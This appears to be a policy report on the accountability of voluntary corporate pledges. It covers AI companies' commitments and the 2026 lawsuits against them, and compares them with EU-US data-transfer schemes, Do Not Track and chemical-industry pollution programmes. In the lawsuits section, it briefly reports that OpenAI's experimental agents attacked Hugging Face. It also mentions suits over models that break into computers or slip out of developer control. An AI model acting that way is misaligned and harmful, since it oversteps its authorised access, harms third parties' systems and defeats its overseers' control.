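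Companies protect themselves by warning investors of what could go wrong. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court allowed a claim on this basis against Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. By the same reasoning, a developer that had already broken a pledge would risk a similar claim if it told investors only that it "may" fail to meet its commitments.

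Companies can also reduce the risk of shareholder suits by promising less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but would take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry took part. Such a conditional promise is hard to break. The prospect of shareholder suits may therefore make AI developers' statements more accurate but their pledges weaker.

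### The free-speech defence

American companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects their pledges. The amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, but it strongly protects political speech, even when some of it is false. An AI company could argue that a promise to the president about how it will develop AI is political speech because it is part of a debate about regulation.

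Nike made a similar argument in the best-known case on the subject, saying it was taking part in a public debate. Marc Kasky, an activist, had sued the company in California in 1998 over statements in press releases and letters about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers, in order to sell its products. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million.

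Under the California approach, a sales page that describes how a company tests its models is probably commercial speech. An executive's article arguing that voluntary commitments work better than laws is political speech. The text of a pledge signed at the White House falls between the two, which is another reason for a plaintiff to rely on what the company told its customers.

### The lawsuits of 2026

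No agency or court appears to have penalised a company for breaking an AI pledge to a government. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, but those claims were about the firms' own services and did not involve a pledge.

US states have been more active, and every state has its own consumer protection law. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, and they do not have to wait for the FTC. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The suit challenges marketing that includes advertisements, assurances to parents and the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission". That phrase would probably count as puffery on its own, but a specific assurance to parents might not.

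In October, eight more states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users.

California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, comes closest to alleging a broken pledge. It concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. He calls these assurances misleading and says OpenAI also broke its own internal policies. The complaint's introduction cites no promise to a government,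 but Bonta could use the same reasoning against a company that had advertised one. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported OpenAI's spokesman's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The complaint relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public officials can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and can obtain an injunction or get their money back, but not damages.

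Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the same law. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups will first have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging.

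The companies' pledges have no obvious role in the groups' case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- building AI systems that improve themselves
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
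- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

A company could do any of these, and lose the case, while keeping every pledge. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rely instead on the companies' statements about the dangers. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and the company's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Such statements may help to show that the companies knew of the risk, but they do little to show deception, because the companies were being frank about it.

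Pledges could still be useful evidence in negligence suits. American courts often let plaintiffs cite a company's own safety rules, or the usual practice in its industry, to show what reasonable care would have involved. A developer that had promised external testing would find it harder to argue that such testing was impractical, though the promise would not be conclusive.

A lawsuit can also affect a company before any judge rules. In September, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The timing suggests the suit had some influence, but the Hugging Face incident had already given OpenAI other reasons to pause.

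Existing law may even discourage companies from keeping a joint pledge. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If that claim succeeds, companies may hesitate to promise one another any restraint that a government has not ordered.

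## What happened when companies broke data-protection promises?

The FTC's longest record of acting on voluntary promises is in data protection, under three successive agreements between the United States and the European Union. Under each agreement, American companies declared to their own government that they would protect Europeans' personal data to an agreed standard. No law required this declaration, but companies that made it gained a valuable legal benefit, and any company that lied about it risked a deception case. No AI pledge has yet combined these features.

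### How Safe Harbor worked

An EU directive of 1995 barred companies from sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. The United States had no general privacy law, so an American firm with European customers or staff might have been unable to move its own records home. In 2000 the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce agreed on a way round this, called Safe Harbor. A company that wanted to join had to:

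- adopt a privacy policy that met seven principles, such as telling people what it collected and giving them somewhere independent to complain
- state publicly that it followed the principles
- send the Commerce Department a declaration to that effect, and renew it every year.

The department then added the company to a public list, and European firms could lawfully send it data. This is called self-certification, because a company's own declaration was enough for it to join. Only companies under the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation could join, which excluded most banks but ensured that a regulator could act against any member that made a false claim.

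On paper, the scheme had all four parts of accountability. The principles set the standard, the list and the published policies gave outsiders some information, and the FTC could judge violations and impose consequences. But the scheme depended on someone checking whether companies followed the principles.

### What outside checks found

The best-known check is Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), in which an Australian consultancy went through all 1,597 entries on the list as it stood on 17 October 2008. Galexia tested only one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints, and removed entries step by step:

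| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, a test file and organisations with no EU data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Membership had lapsed | 462 | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy was unreachable or did not mention Safe Harbor | 184 | 925 |
| Policy named no body to handle complaints | 279 | 646 |
| Complaints body was too expensive for consumers | 107 | 539 |
| Claimed a seal or complaints service it did not have | 34 | 505 |
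| Policy was available only by password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Used an unauthorised seal or claimed official certification | 6 | 348 |

So 348 of the 1,109 current members, or 31%, met the basic requirements. Two of the steps are debatable. Some policies behind a password may have covered only a company's own employees, who could read them. The step about expensive complaints bodies reflects Galexia's view of what consumers can afford, though that view is hard to disagree with. One body charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint would have cost at least $1,430. Even if every company removed at those two steps had passed all the others, 503 members would still have failed.

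Galexia also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed Safe Harbor membership on their websites, many of them for several years. Of these, 36 also displayed a seal from a private scheme that vouched for their membership. Anyone could have found these false claims by comparing a website with the public list. Galexia suggested that the EU warn consumers and businesses to check the list.

The FTC had brought no Safe Harbor cases by then, eight years after the scheme began. It had promised to give priority to complaints referred by European authorities, but it received hardly any. The first case came in August 2009, against an American business that falsely claimed to be certified (Lee 2009). The business sold electronics to British shoppers, and the FTC also accused it of misleading them about where it was based. Six more cases followed that October, bringing the 2009 total to seven, or about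 one for every 29 false claims that Galexia had counted the year before.

### What the FTC punished

The FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement* lists the 39 cases the FTC counted under Safe Harbor and the 26 under its successor, Privacy Shield, up to 2022. The list does not sort them by type, but the charges fall into two groups. Most were that the company claimed to be a member after letting its membership lapse or without having finished joining. The others were that the company broke the principles in how it handled people's data.

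| Scheme | Cases | False or lapsed membership | Mishandled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 39 | 36 | 3 (Google, Facebook, Myspace) |
| Privacy Shield | 26 | 23 | 3 (Twitter, CafePress, Flo Health) |

A law firm's briefing, *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website*, also reports 36 settled cases over claims of Safe Harbor membership. The Privacy Shield case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, could be classified either way. The FTC accused the company of harvesting Facebook users' data by deception, but the Privacy Shield part of the case concerned a lapsed membership.

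Many of the companies in the larger group were small or had little to do with technology, including a bagel maker, a racing school and three American football teams. The usual outcome was a 20-year order with no fine. Fantage, which ran an online game for children, accepted one after letting its certification lapse. The order covers claims about any privacy programme run by a government or a self-regulatory body, and requires Fantage to tell the FTC in advance about changes that could affect its compliance (*A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026*, 2026).

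The few cases about mishandled data eventually had larger consequences. In 2010 Google launched a social network, Buzz, using information that people had given it for email. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive and broke the Safe Harbor principles on notice and choice. Google settled in 2011 by accepting an order, and in 2012 it paid $22.5 million for violating that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. Facebook accepted a similar order and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Neither penalty was for a breach of Safe Harbor, and the FTC could probably have obtained both orders without Safe Harbor, because the companies had also broken promises to their users.

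Google's order, which lasts into the 2030s, forbids it to misrepresent its compliance with any privacy, security or other compliance programme sponsored by a government or anyone else. No court has decided whether an AI pledge counts as such a programme. If one ruled that it does, Google could be fined the first time it falsely claimed to be keeping a pledge.

The FTC brought ten Safe Harbor cases from 2009 to 2012 and 29 between January 2014 and August 2015. Between those two periods, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected from internet companies. The European Commission then demanded thirteen improvements to Safe Harbor, and the European Parliament called for its suspension. The FTC's legal powers had not changed, but the United States now risked losing the scheme, which probably explains much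 of the increase.

### A certifier that skipped its checks

Many members paid a private company to review their privacy policies and handle complaints. The best known was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on thousands of websites. Its clients paid for the seal, so it had a reason not to be too strict. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Economists expect this kind of adverse selection when a good reputation is cheap to buy.

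TRUSTe told the public it rechecked every client each year. In November 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also said TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a business in 2008. TRUSTe replied that the missed checks were fewer than a tenth of those due. It settled by accepting an order and paying $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check.

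The FTC could act because TRUSTe had made a specific public claim about how often it checked. But the FTC took years to notice, even though the evidence was in TRUSTe's own files. TRUSTe stayed in business, and companies can still choose it to handle complaints under the current EU-US agreement.

### How the first two schemes ended

In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The case reached the European Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbor on 6 October 2015. In 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield in a second case that Schrems started. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the court struck down both because US surveillance did not meet EU standards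 on privacy and redress.

Companies' broken promises did not bring down either scheme, and members that had kept every promise lost the benefit too. The court would have struck down Safe Harbor even if every company had complied fully, though it did say in 2015 that a self-certification system is reliable only if someone can detect and punish breaches in practice.

Privacy Shield, which replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, dealt with several of the faults Galexia had found. The Commerce Department now had to check applications before listing a company and to search for false claims. Complaints bodies had to be free to the consumer. Under the Privacy Shield text reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Non-EU Use*, the department would also publish a clear warning about companies it had removed from the list, and those companies could no longer receive European data under the scheme.

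The FTC's first three Privacy Shield cases, in 2017, were about whether companies were members. One was against the printing company TCPrinting.net, which had never finished joining even though its policy promised to "remain compliant and current with Privacy Shield at all times". The FTC later took action against four more companies that had applied without completing the process and a fifth that had let its membership lapse.

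Some of these cases went slightly further. The FTC said that two companies with lapsed memberships, Global Data Vault and TDARX, had also "substantively violated" the principles by failing to verify each year that their statements were accurate and to confirm that they would keep protecting data they had already received. Their settlements required them to keep protecting the data, return it or delete it. These duties are procedural, but the duty to keep protecting data matters to the people concerned, because a company that leaves a scheme still has their data.

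All three Privacy Shield cases about mishandled data came after the court had struck the scheme down. The FTC acted against Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, in 2021 and against CafePress and Twitter in 2022. Twitter had targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people gave it for security, and it paid $150 million because it was under an earlier order. A company that had promised to follow the principles could still have deceived people, even if the promise no longer gave it access to European data.

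### The Data Privacy Framework in late 2026

The third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, began in July 2023. Joining is cheap, with annual fees of $260 to $5,530 depending on a company's revenue (LaCasse, 2026, *IAPP Global Summit 2026*). Large companies can use contracts with standard clauses instead, and many use both, but the framework is especially useful to small firms. By November 2026 it had more than 3,700 members.

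Companies face stricter checks when joining the framework than they did under Safe Harbor. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), Commerce Department staff read each applicant's draft privacy policy and confirm with the complaints body that the company has registered. They had rejected 33 applications by July 2024, when the framework had about 2,800 members. The department removes companies that fail to renew from the list and publishes the reason.

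Supervision after entry looked much weaker. In the first year the department relied mainly on occasional web and media searches, detected no breaches of the principles and referred no company to the FTC. With 2,800 members, the lack of detected breaches probably reflects weak searches more than good compliance. The FTC said that it looked for breaches of the framework in every privacy investigation and that several members were under investigation, but by October 2024 it had issued no decision enforcing it. The Commission asked both agencies to do more. DataGuidance reported that the EU's data protection regulators also said the automated checks the department was planning could not replace individual investigations.

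Complaints provide little further check on whether companies keep their promises. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that handles complaints for 709 members, received 107 in the year to July 2026. *Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2025-2026* (Sridhar, Osei-Tutu and Sullivan, 2026) classed only one of these as potentially eligible. People rarely know which American company holds their data, let alone whether it has misused it. Members must also verify each year that their public statements are true, but they can do this themselves. Nine members paid BBB National Programs for an independent review.

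The FTC's position is now in doubt as well. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. EU law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision approving the framework, and Schrems, who founded noyb, called on the Commission to withdraw that decision. Talus's *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), written for the EU's data protection regulators, raised the ruling with the Commission in July and asked for a review. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued that commissioners a president can dismiss at will cannot provide oversight comparable to the European standard.

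The officials who run the framework disagree. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the American director, Alex Greenstein, as saying that the FTC's authority to police companies' public commitments "remains". The FTC does still have those legal powers, but the critics worry about who decides when to use them. Two court challenges may settle the matter. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, is waiting for the European Court of Justice to rule on his appeal, and Schrems's lawyers have been drafting a new case.

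The ruling also affects AI pledges, because the president who called the White House accord morally binding can now dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to bring a deception case over it.

### Do Not Track

By early 2012, browser makers had begun to offer a setting called Do Not Track, which asks every website not to follow the user around the internet. Websites can ignore the request. At a White House event on 23 February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of trade associations, promised that its members would respect it, and said that this would take about nine months. The White House said that the companies involved delivered almost 90% of the advertising based on people's browsing, and that the FTC would be able to enforce the commitment.

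The promise was limited from the start. Companies would stop using the data to target advertisements but could still collect it for purposes such as market research. The promise also applied only to users who had actively chosen the setting. At the end of May, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would turn the setting on by default. Advertisers objected that such a signal expressed Microsoft's choice, not the user's. In October 2012, a month before the nine months were up, the alliance said its members did not have to respect signals that a browser maker had set.

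After that, the promise lapsed by degrees:

- **September 2013:** The alliance left the working group, run by the web's main standards body, that was trying to define what websites should do on receiving the signal.
- **April 2014:** Yahoo, which had respected the signal, stopped doing so.
- **January 2019:** The working group closed without finishing a standard.

The FTC never brought a case against the alliance's members over this. A trade body had made the promise for them, and most members had never told their users that they respected the signal, so the FTC had few statements it could call false. No public register showed which companies had agreed to take part, and no company had to renew its promise each year. A company that respected the signal lost advertising revenue and gained no access to anything in return, while its rivals kept tracking. The threat of regulation was also fading,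 as a Senate bill to make Do Not Track compulsory never came to a vote.

The advertisers had a reasonable complaint about Microsoft, since its default setting would have made their promise far more expensive than the one they had agreed to. But they could still have respected the signals that users of other browsers had chosen to send, and most did not.

A similar signal later succeeded in California, where the law requires companies to treat it as a request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it, among other things, of ignoring the signal.

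### Did the FTC only punish paperwork?

Fifty-nine of the 65 cases on the FTC's list concerned whether a company was a member. It is unclear how much Europeans gained from these cases, because membership doesn't show how a company treats data. A bagel maker that forgets to renew a form may still treat its customers' data well, while a company with an up-to-date form may be selling its customers' data.

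The paperwork cases had some value. A company whose membership has lapsed has stopped renewing its promise, so its claim to be a member misleads people who rely on it. These cases also take little work to bring, because the evidence is a web page and a public list. They may have persuaded other companies to renew on time or remove the claim. But nobody seems to have measured whether members handled data better than similar companies outside the schemes. At most, the record shows that the FTC made false claims of membership riskier, after nine years and pressure from Europe.

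The objection is therefore mostly right about what the FTC achieved, but the design still had some use. Do Not Track had the backing of the White House and most of the industry, yet it left regulators almost nothing to act on. Safe Harbor offered companies something they wanted, so thousands signed a specific, dated statement in their own name. Those statements made it possible to catch companies that had signed falsely, and occasionally gave the FTC an extra charge against a company as large as Google.

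The scheme was weak because a company's access to European data depended on membership and hardly at all on conduct. A company joined by filing a declaration and stayed in by filing another each year. It could mishandle the data without much risk of losing its place, because nobody routinely checked its practices. In the earlier inequality, the chance of detection, d, was moderate for a lapsed membership once the FTC began looking, and very low for every other violation.

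A government that wanted to do better with AI could offer signatories a benefit they would not want to lose, such as eligibility for public contracts, and require them to pass an annual outside audit to keep it. It would also need to publish a list of the companies that passed. The White House accord asks for outside auditors, but the benefits of signing don't depend on passing an audit.

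## Did the chemical industry's voluntary programmes cut pollution?

For the chemical industry, economists have been able to compare members of voluntary programmes with similar companies outside them, a comparison missing for Safe Harbor. They could do this because American law has required factories to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987. They have used the reports to test Responsible Care, a promise the industry made to the public, and 33/50, a promise companies made to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Pollution fell a great deal under both programmes. Responsible Care seems to have caused none of the fall, and economists still disagree about how much of it 33/50 caused.

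### A promise to the public

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company. A few years earlier, Dow Canada had found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Even a well-run company therefore stood to lose from its competitors' accidents.

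The industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. Companies made the promise to the public and to their trade association, which required every member to sign, rather than to a government. But they made it under threat of regulation. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian companies hoped voluntary action would prevent restrictive rules, and Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, described the Australian version as partly an attempt to reduce demands for stricter regulation. Even so, several Canadian companies at first hesitated to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use the code as the standard of care after an accident.

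The American code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no emissions targets. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the first decade.

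### The register that made a test possible

Responsible Care gave outsiders almost no way to check what its members did, but they could use a separate source, the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created this public register of toxic emissions in 1986, partly in response to Bhopal. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report for any year in which it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds. EPA publishes the figures for each site.

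The register is flawed because companies estimate their own emissions, so a new estimation method can look like a change in pollution, and because they do not report how much they manufacture. But it covers companies inside and outside Responsible Care, and it started before the American programme did. Researchers need both the comparison with non-members and the earlier data, because a fall in total emissions proves very little by itself.

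Suppose the companies in a voluntary programme emit 600 tonnes a year and the rest of the industry emits 400. Over the next five years, every company cuts its emissions by 40% by switching to a new solvent that is cheaper and cleaner. The trade association can truthfully announce that its members have cut their annual emissions by 240 tonnes, but the programme achieved nothing, because the members would have switched anyway.

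Now suppose that joining made the members complacent, so that they cut only 30% and emit 420 tonnes. The association can still announce a cut of 180 tonnes, even though its members emit about 17% more than they would have without the programme.

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without a programme (the counterfactual), so they usually estimate it from companies that did not join. This works only if those companies otherwise resemble the members, and companies that choose to join are often different to begin with.

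### What happened to members' emissions

King and Lenox published the first large comparison in 2000. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the factories.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

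They found that companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

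The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse was weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve them. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few companies had joined or left. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. After 1990, members kept improving at about their old pace while non-members began to improve faster, possibly because, as King and Lenox mention, the programme turned public attention towards companies that had not joined.

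Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* tries to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get advice, and better than it is if companies that already plan to cut pollution join for the good publicity.

Their solution relied on whole companies joining the programme, while pollution happens at each plant. Suppose local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up its plant there. That makes Responsible Care cheaper for Dow to join, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the New Jersey politicians have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether a plant would be in the programme, and see whether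 the predicted members polluted less. They also used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

In their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average, and in several versions of the calculation it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and put the effect higher, estimating that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect of joining was equal to losing nearly four years of that decline.

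The exact figure should be treated with some caution because it changed so much between versions. The method also assumes that Dow does not apply what it learns in New Jersey at its plant in Louisiana, which a large company might well do. The result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the working paper's unadjusted figures, air pollution per employee fell faster at members' plants than at the others. But neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox, using different methods, had also found no benefit.

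A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. King and Lenox suggest that membership in a voluntary programme protects a company from campaigners and from blame after an accident, so the company has less reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

### The move to outside certification

The industry had some reasonable replies. Responsible Care also covered emergency planning, transport and relations with neighbours, which an emissions register does not measure. In Canada, the trade association reported that its members had cut their emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while increasing production. Moffet and colleagues thought government programmes and legal limits were partly responsible. But they found agreement, even among outsiders, that Responsible Care had helped spread the cuts from a few leaders to every member.

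American industry leaders were less satisfied and publicly admitted that the results had been disappointing. The association introduced a voluntary review by other companies in 1996 and announced in 2002 that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, give another reason for the change. By 2002 the law required 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart.

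Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with others in the industry before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, they found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

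Potoski and Prakash, by contrast, found that ISO 14001 reduced pollution, though researchers disagree about that standard as well. ISO 14001 also uses outside auditors, and the association modelled its certificate on it. Under both schemes, the auditor checks whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so a company can pass with modest goals. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of its risk-management procedures without its models becoming any safer.

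The American nuclear industry had more success with a similar programme. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another. It also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

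### A numerical target: 33/50

In 1991 EPA began asking companies for more exact promises. It chose 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, and set a national goal of cutting releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Each company could choose its own target. Bad publicity had already made some companies eager to volunteer. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reports that after an advertisement named polluters, the most prominent of them immediately approached EPA with pledges.

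About 1,300 companies joined the programme. They were 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the releases. The programme met its own target a year early, as releases fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994. They fell further to 672 million in 1995 (EPA, 1999).

Before the programme ended, Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, concluded in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that most of the reductions reported so far could not readily be credited to 33/50, because companies had made many of them before it began and non-members had made others. EPA's final figures have the same problem. Of the total fall of 824 million pounds, 231 million came before 1991. Non-members cut their releases by 40% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 64% for members.

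Using 1988 as the starting point also made the pledges easier to keep. The companies whose pledges EPA could measure had promised to cut a total of 370 million pounds. By 1990, before EPA had invited anyone to join, they had already cut 164 million pounds.

How much credit the programme deserves depends on what would have happened without it. The table applies five assumptions to EPA's totals. The calculations are illustrative and original to this report.

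| Assumption about what would have happened without 33/50 | Cut credited to 33/50 by 1995 (million pounds) |
|---|---|
| No company would have cut its releases after 1988 | 824 |
| Members would have made no further cuts after 1990, and non-members' cuts had nothing to do with 33/50 | 406 |
| Members would have cut at the same rate as non-members after 1990 | 139 |
| Members would have continued at their own 1988–1990 rate | 82 |
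| Members would have continued at that rate, and then sped up as much as non-members did | −14 |

In the last row, members released slightly more than the assumption predicts, so on that assumption the programme had no benefit. The assumption may be too harsh. Two years is a short period for estimating a trend, and EPA wrote to thousands of companies that never joined, some of which may have cut their releases as a result. But depending on the assumption used, the same data can support anything from a large success to a failure.

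Some of the cuts were also compulsory. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to phase them out. These two chemicals account for 180 million pounds of the fall, more than a fifth of the total. A 1990 law had listed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, so companies could expect stricter limits on them.

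The best evidence for the programme is that releases of the 33/50 chemicals, excluding the two that deplete ozone, fell by 40% between 1990 and 1995, while releases of the other chemicals on the register fell by 25%. The programme may explain part of that gap, but so may the 1990 law.

Economists who have tried to separate these causes disagree. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008), Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturers and corrected for the likelihood that companies already planning cuts would join. They estimated that membership reduced releases by more than 45% of members' 1990 level, with most of the effect in 1992, the first full year. An earlier study by Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon put the effect at less than 19%.

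Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect. Among companies that had joined, they compared 33/50 releases from facilities that had made their own commitment with releases from those that had not. This removes many differences between companies, but it could miss a real effect. If a parent company told all its factories to help meet its pledge, those without their own commitment would have cut their releases too. 33/50 probably did more than Responsible Care, but much less than EPA's headline figure suggests.

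### What happened to companies that missed their targets

EPA could check the companies' numerical pledges against the results in the register. Of the 779 companies whose pledges it could measure, 593 met or beat their targets and 186, or 24%, did not. Those 186 had promised to cut a combined 54 million pounds but cut 14 million, all of it before 1991. Their releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995.

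EPA offered companies technical advice and publicity for success, including certificates for the largest cuts. The programme had a clear standard, good information and a capable judge, but no penalty for missing a target or dropping out. Most companies kept their pledges anyway, which suggests either that they valued the agency's goodwill or that the targets were easy.

Innes and Sam found signs that regulators' goodwill mattered. EPA had said that joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from normal inspections and non-members no extra attention. Yet companies that regulators had recently inspected or taken action against were more likely to join. Roughly half of the companies in the sample joined, and a recent enforcement action raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points. After joining, members' facilities received fewer inspections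 than otherwise similar ones (26% or 37% fewer in 1995, depending on the statistical model) and were 44% less likely to face enforcement action.

This pattern is consistent with companies joining because they expected gentler treatment, though it doesn't establish what motivated managers or that EPA intended to reward them. If the reward was real, it was probably worth more to a polluter than a certificate. But Innes and Sam measured the effect of membership, not of keeping a pledge. A regulator that treats a company more gently as soon as it signs is less able to respond if the company then does nothing.

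### PFOA: a pledge that all eight companies kept

EPA had a clearer success with perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a chemical used to make non-stick and stain-resistant products. It lasts a very long time in the environment and in people's blood. In January 2006 EPA invited the eight leading companies in the business, including DuPont and 3M, to join its PFOA Stewardship Program. All eight joined. They promised to cut emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts left in their products, by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All the companies said they had met the goals.

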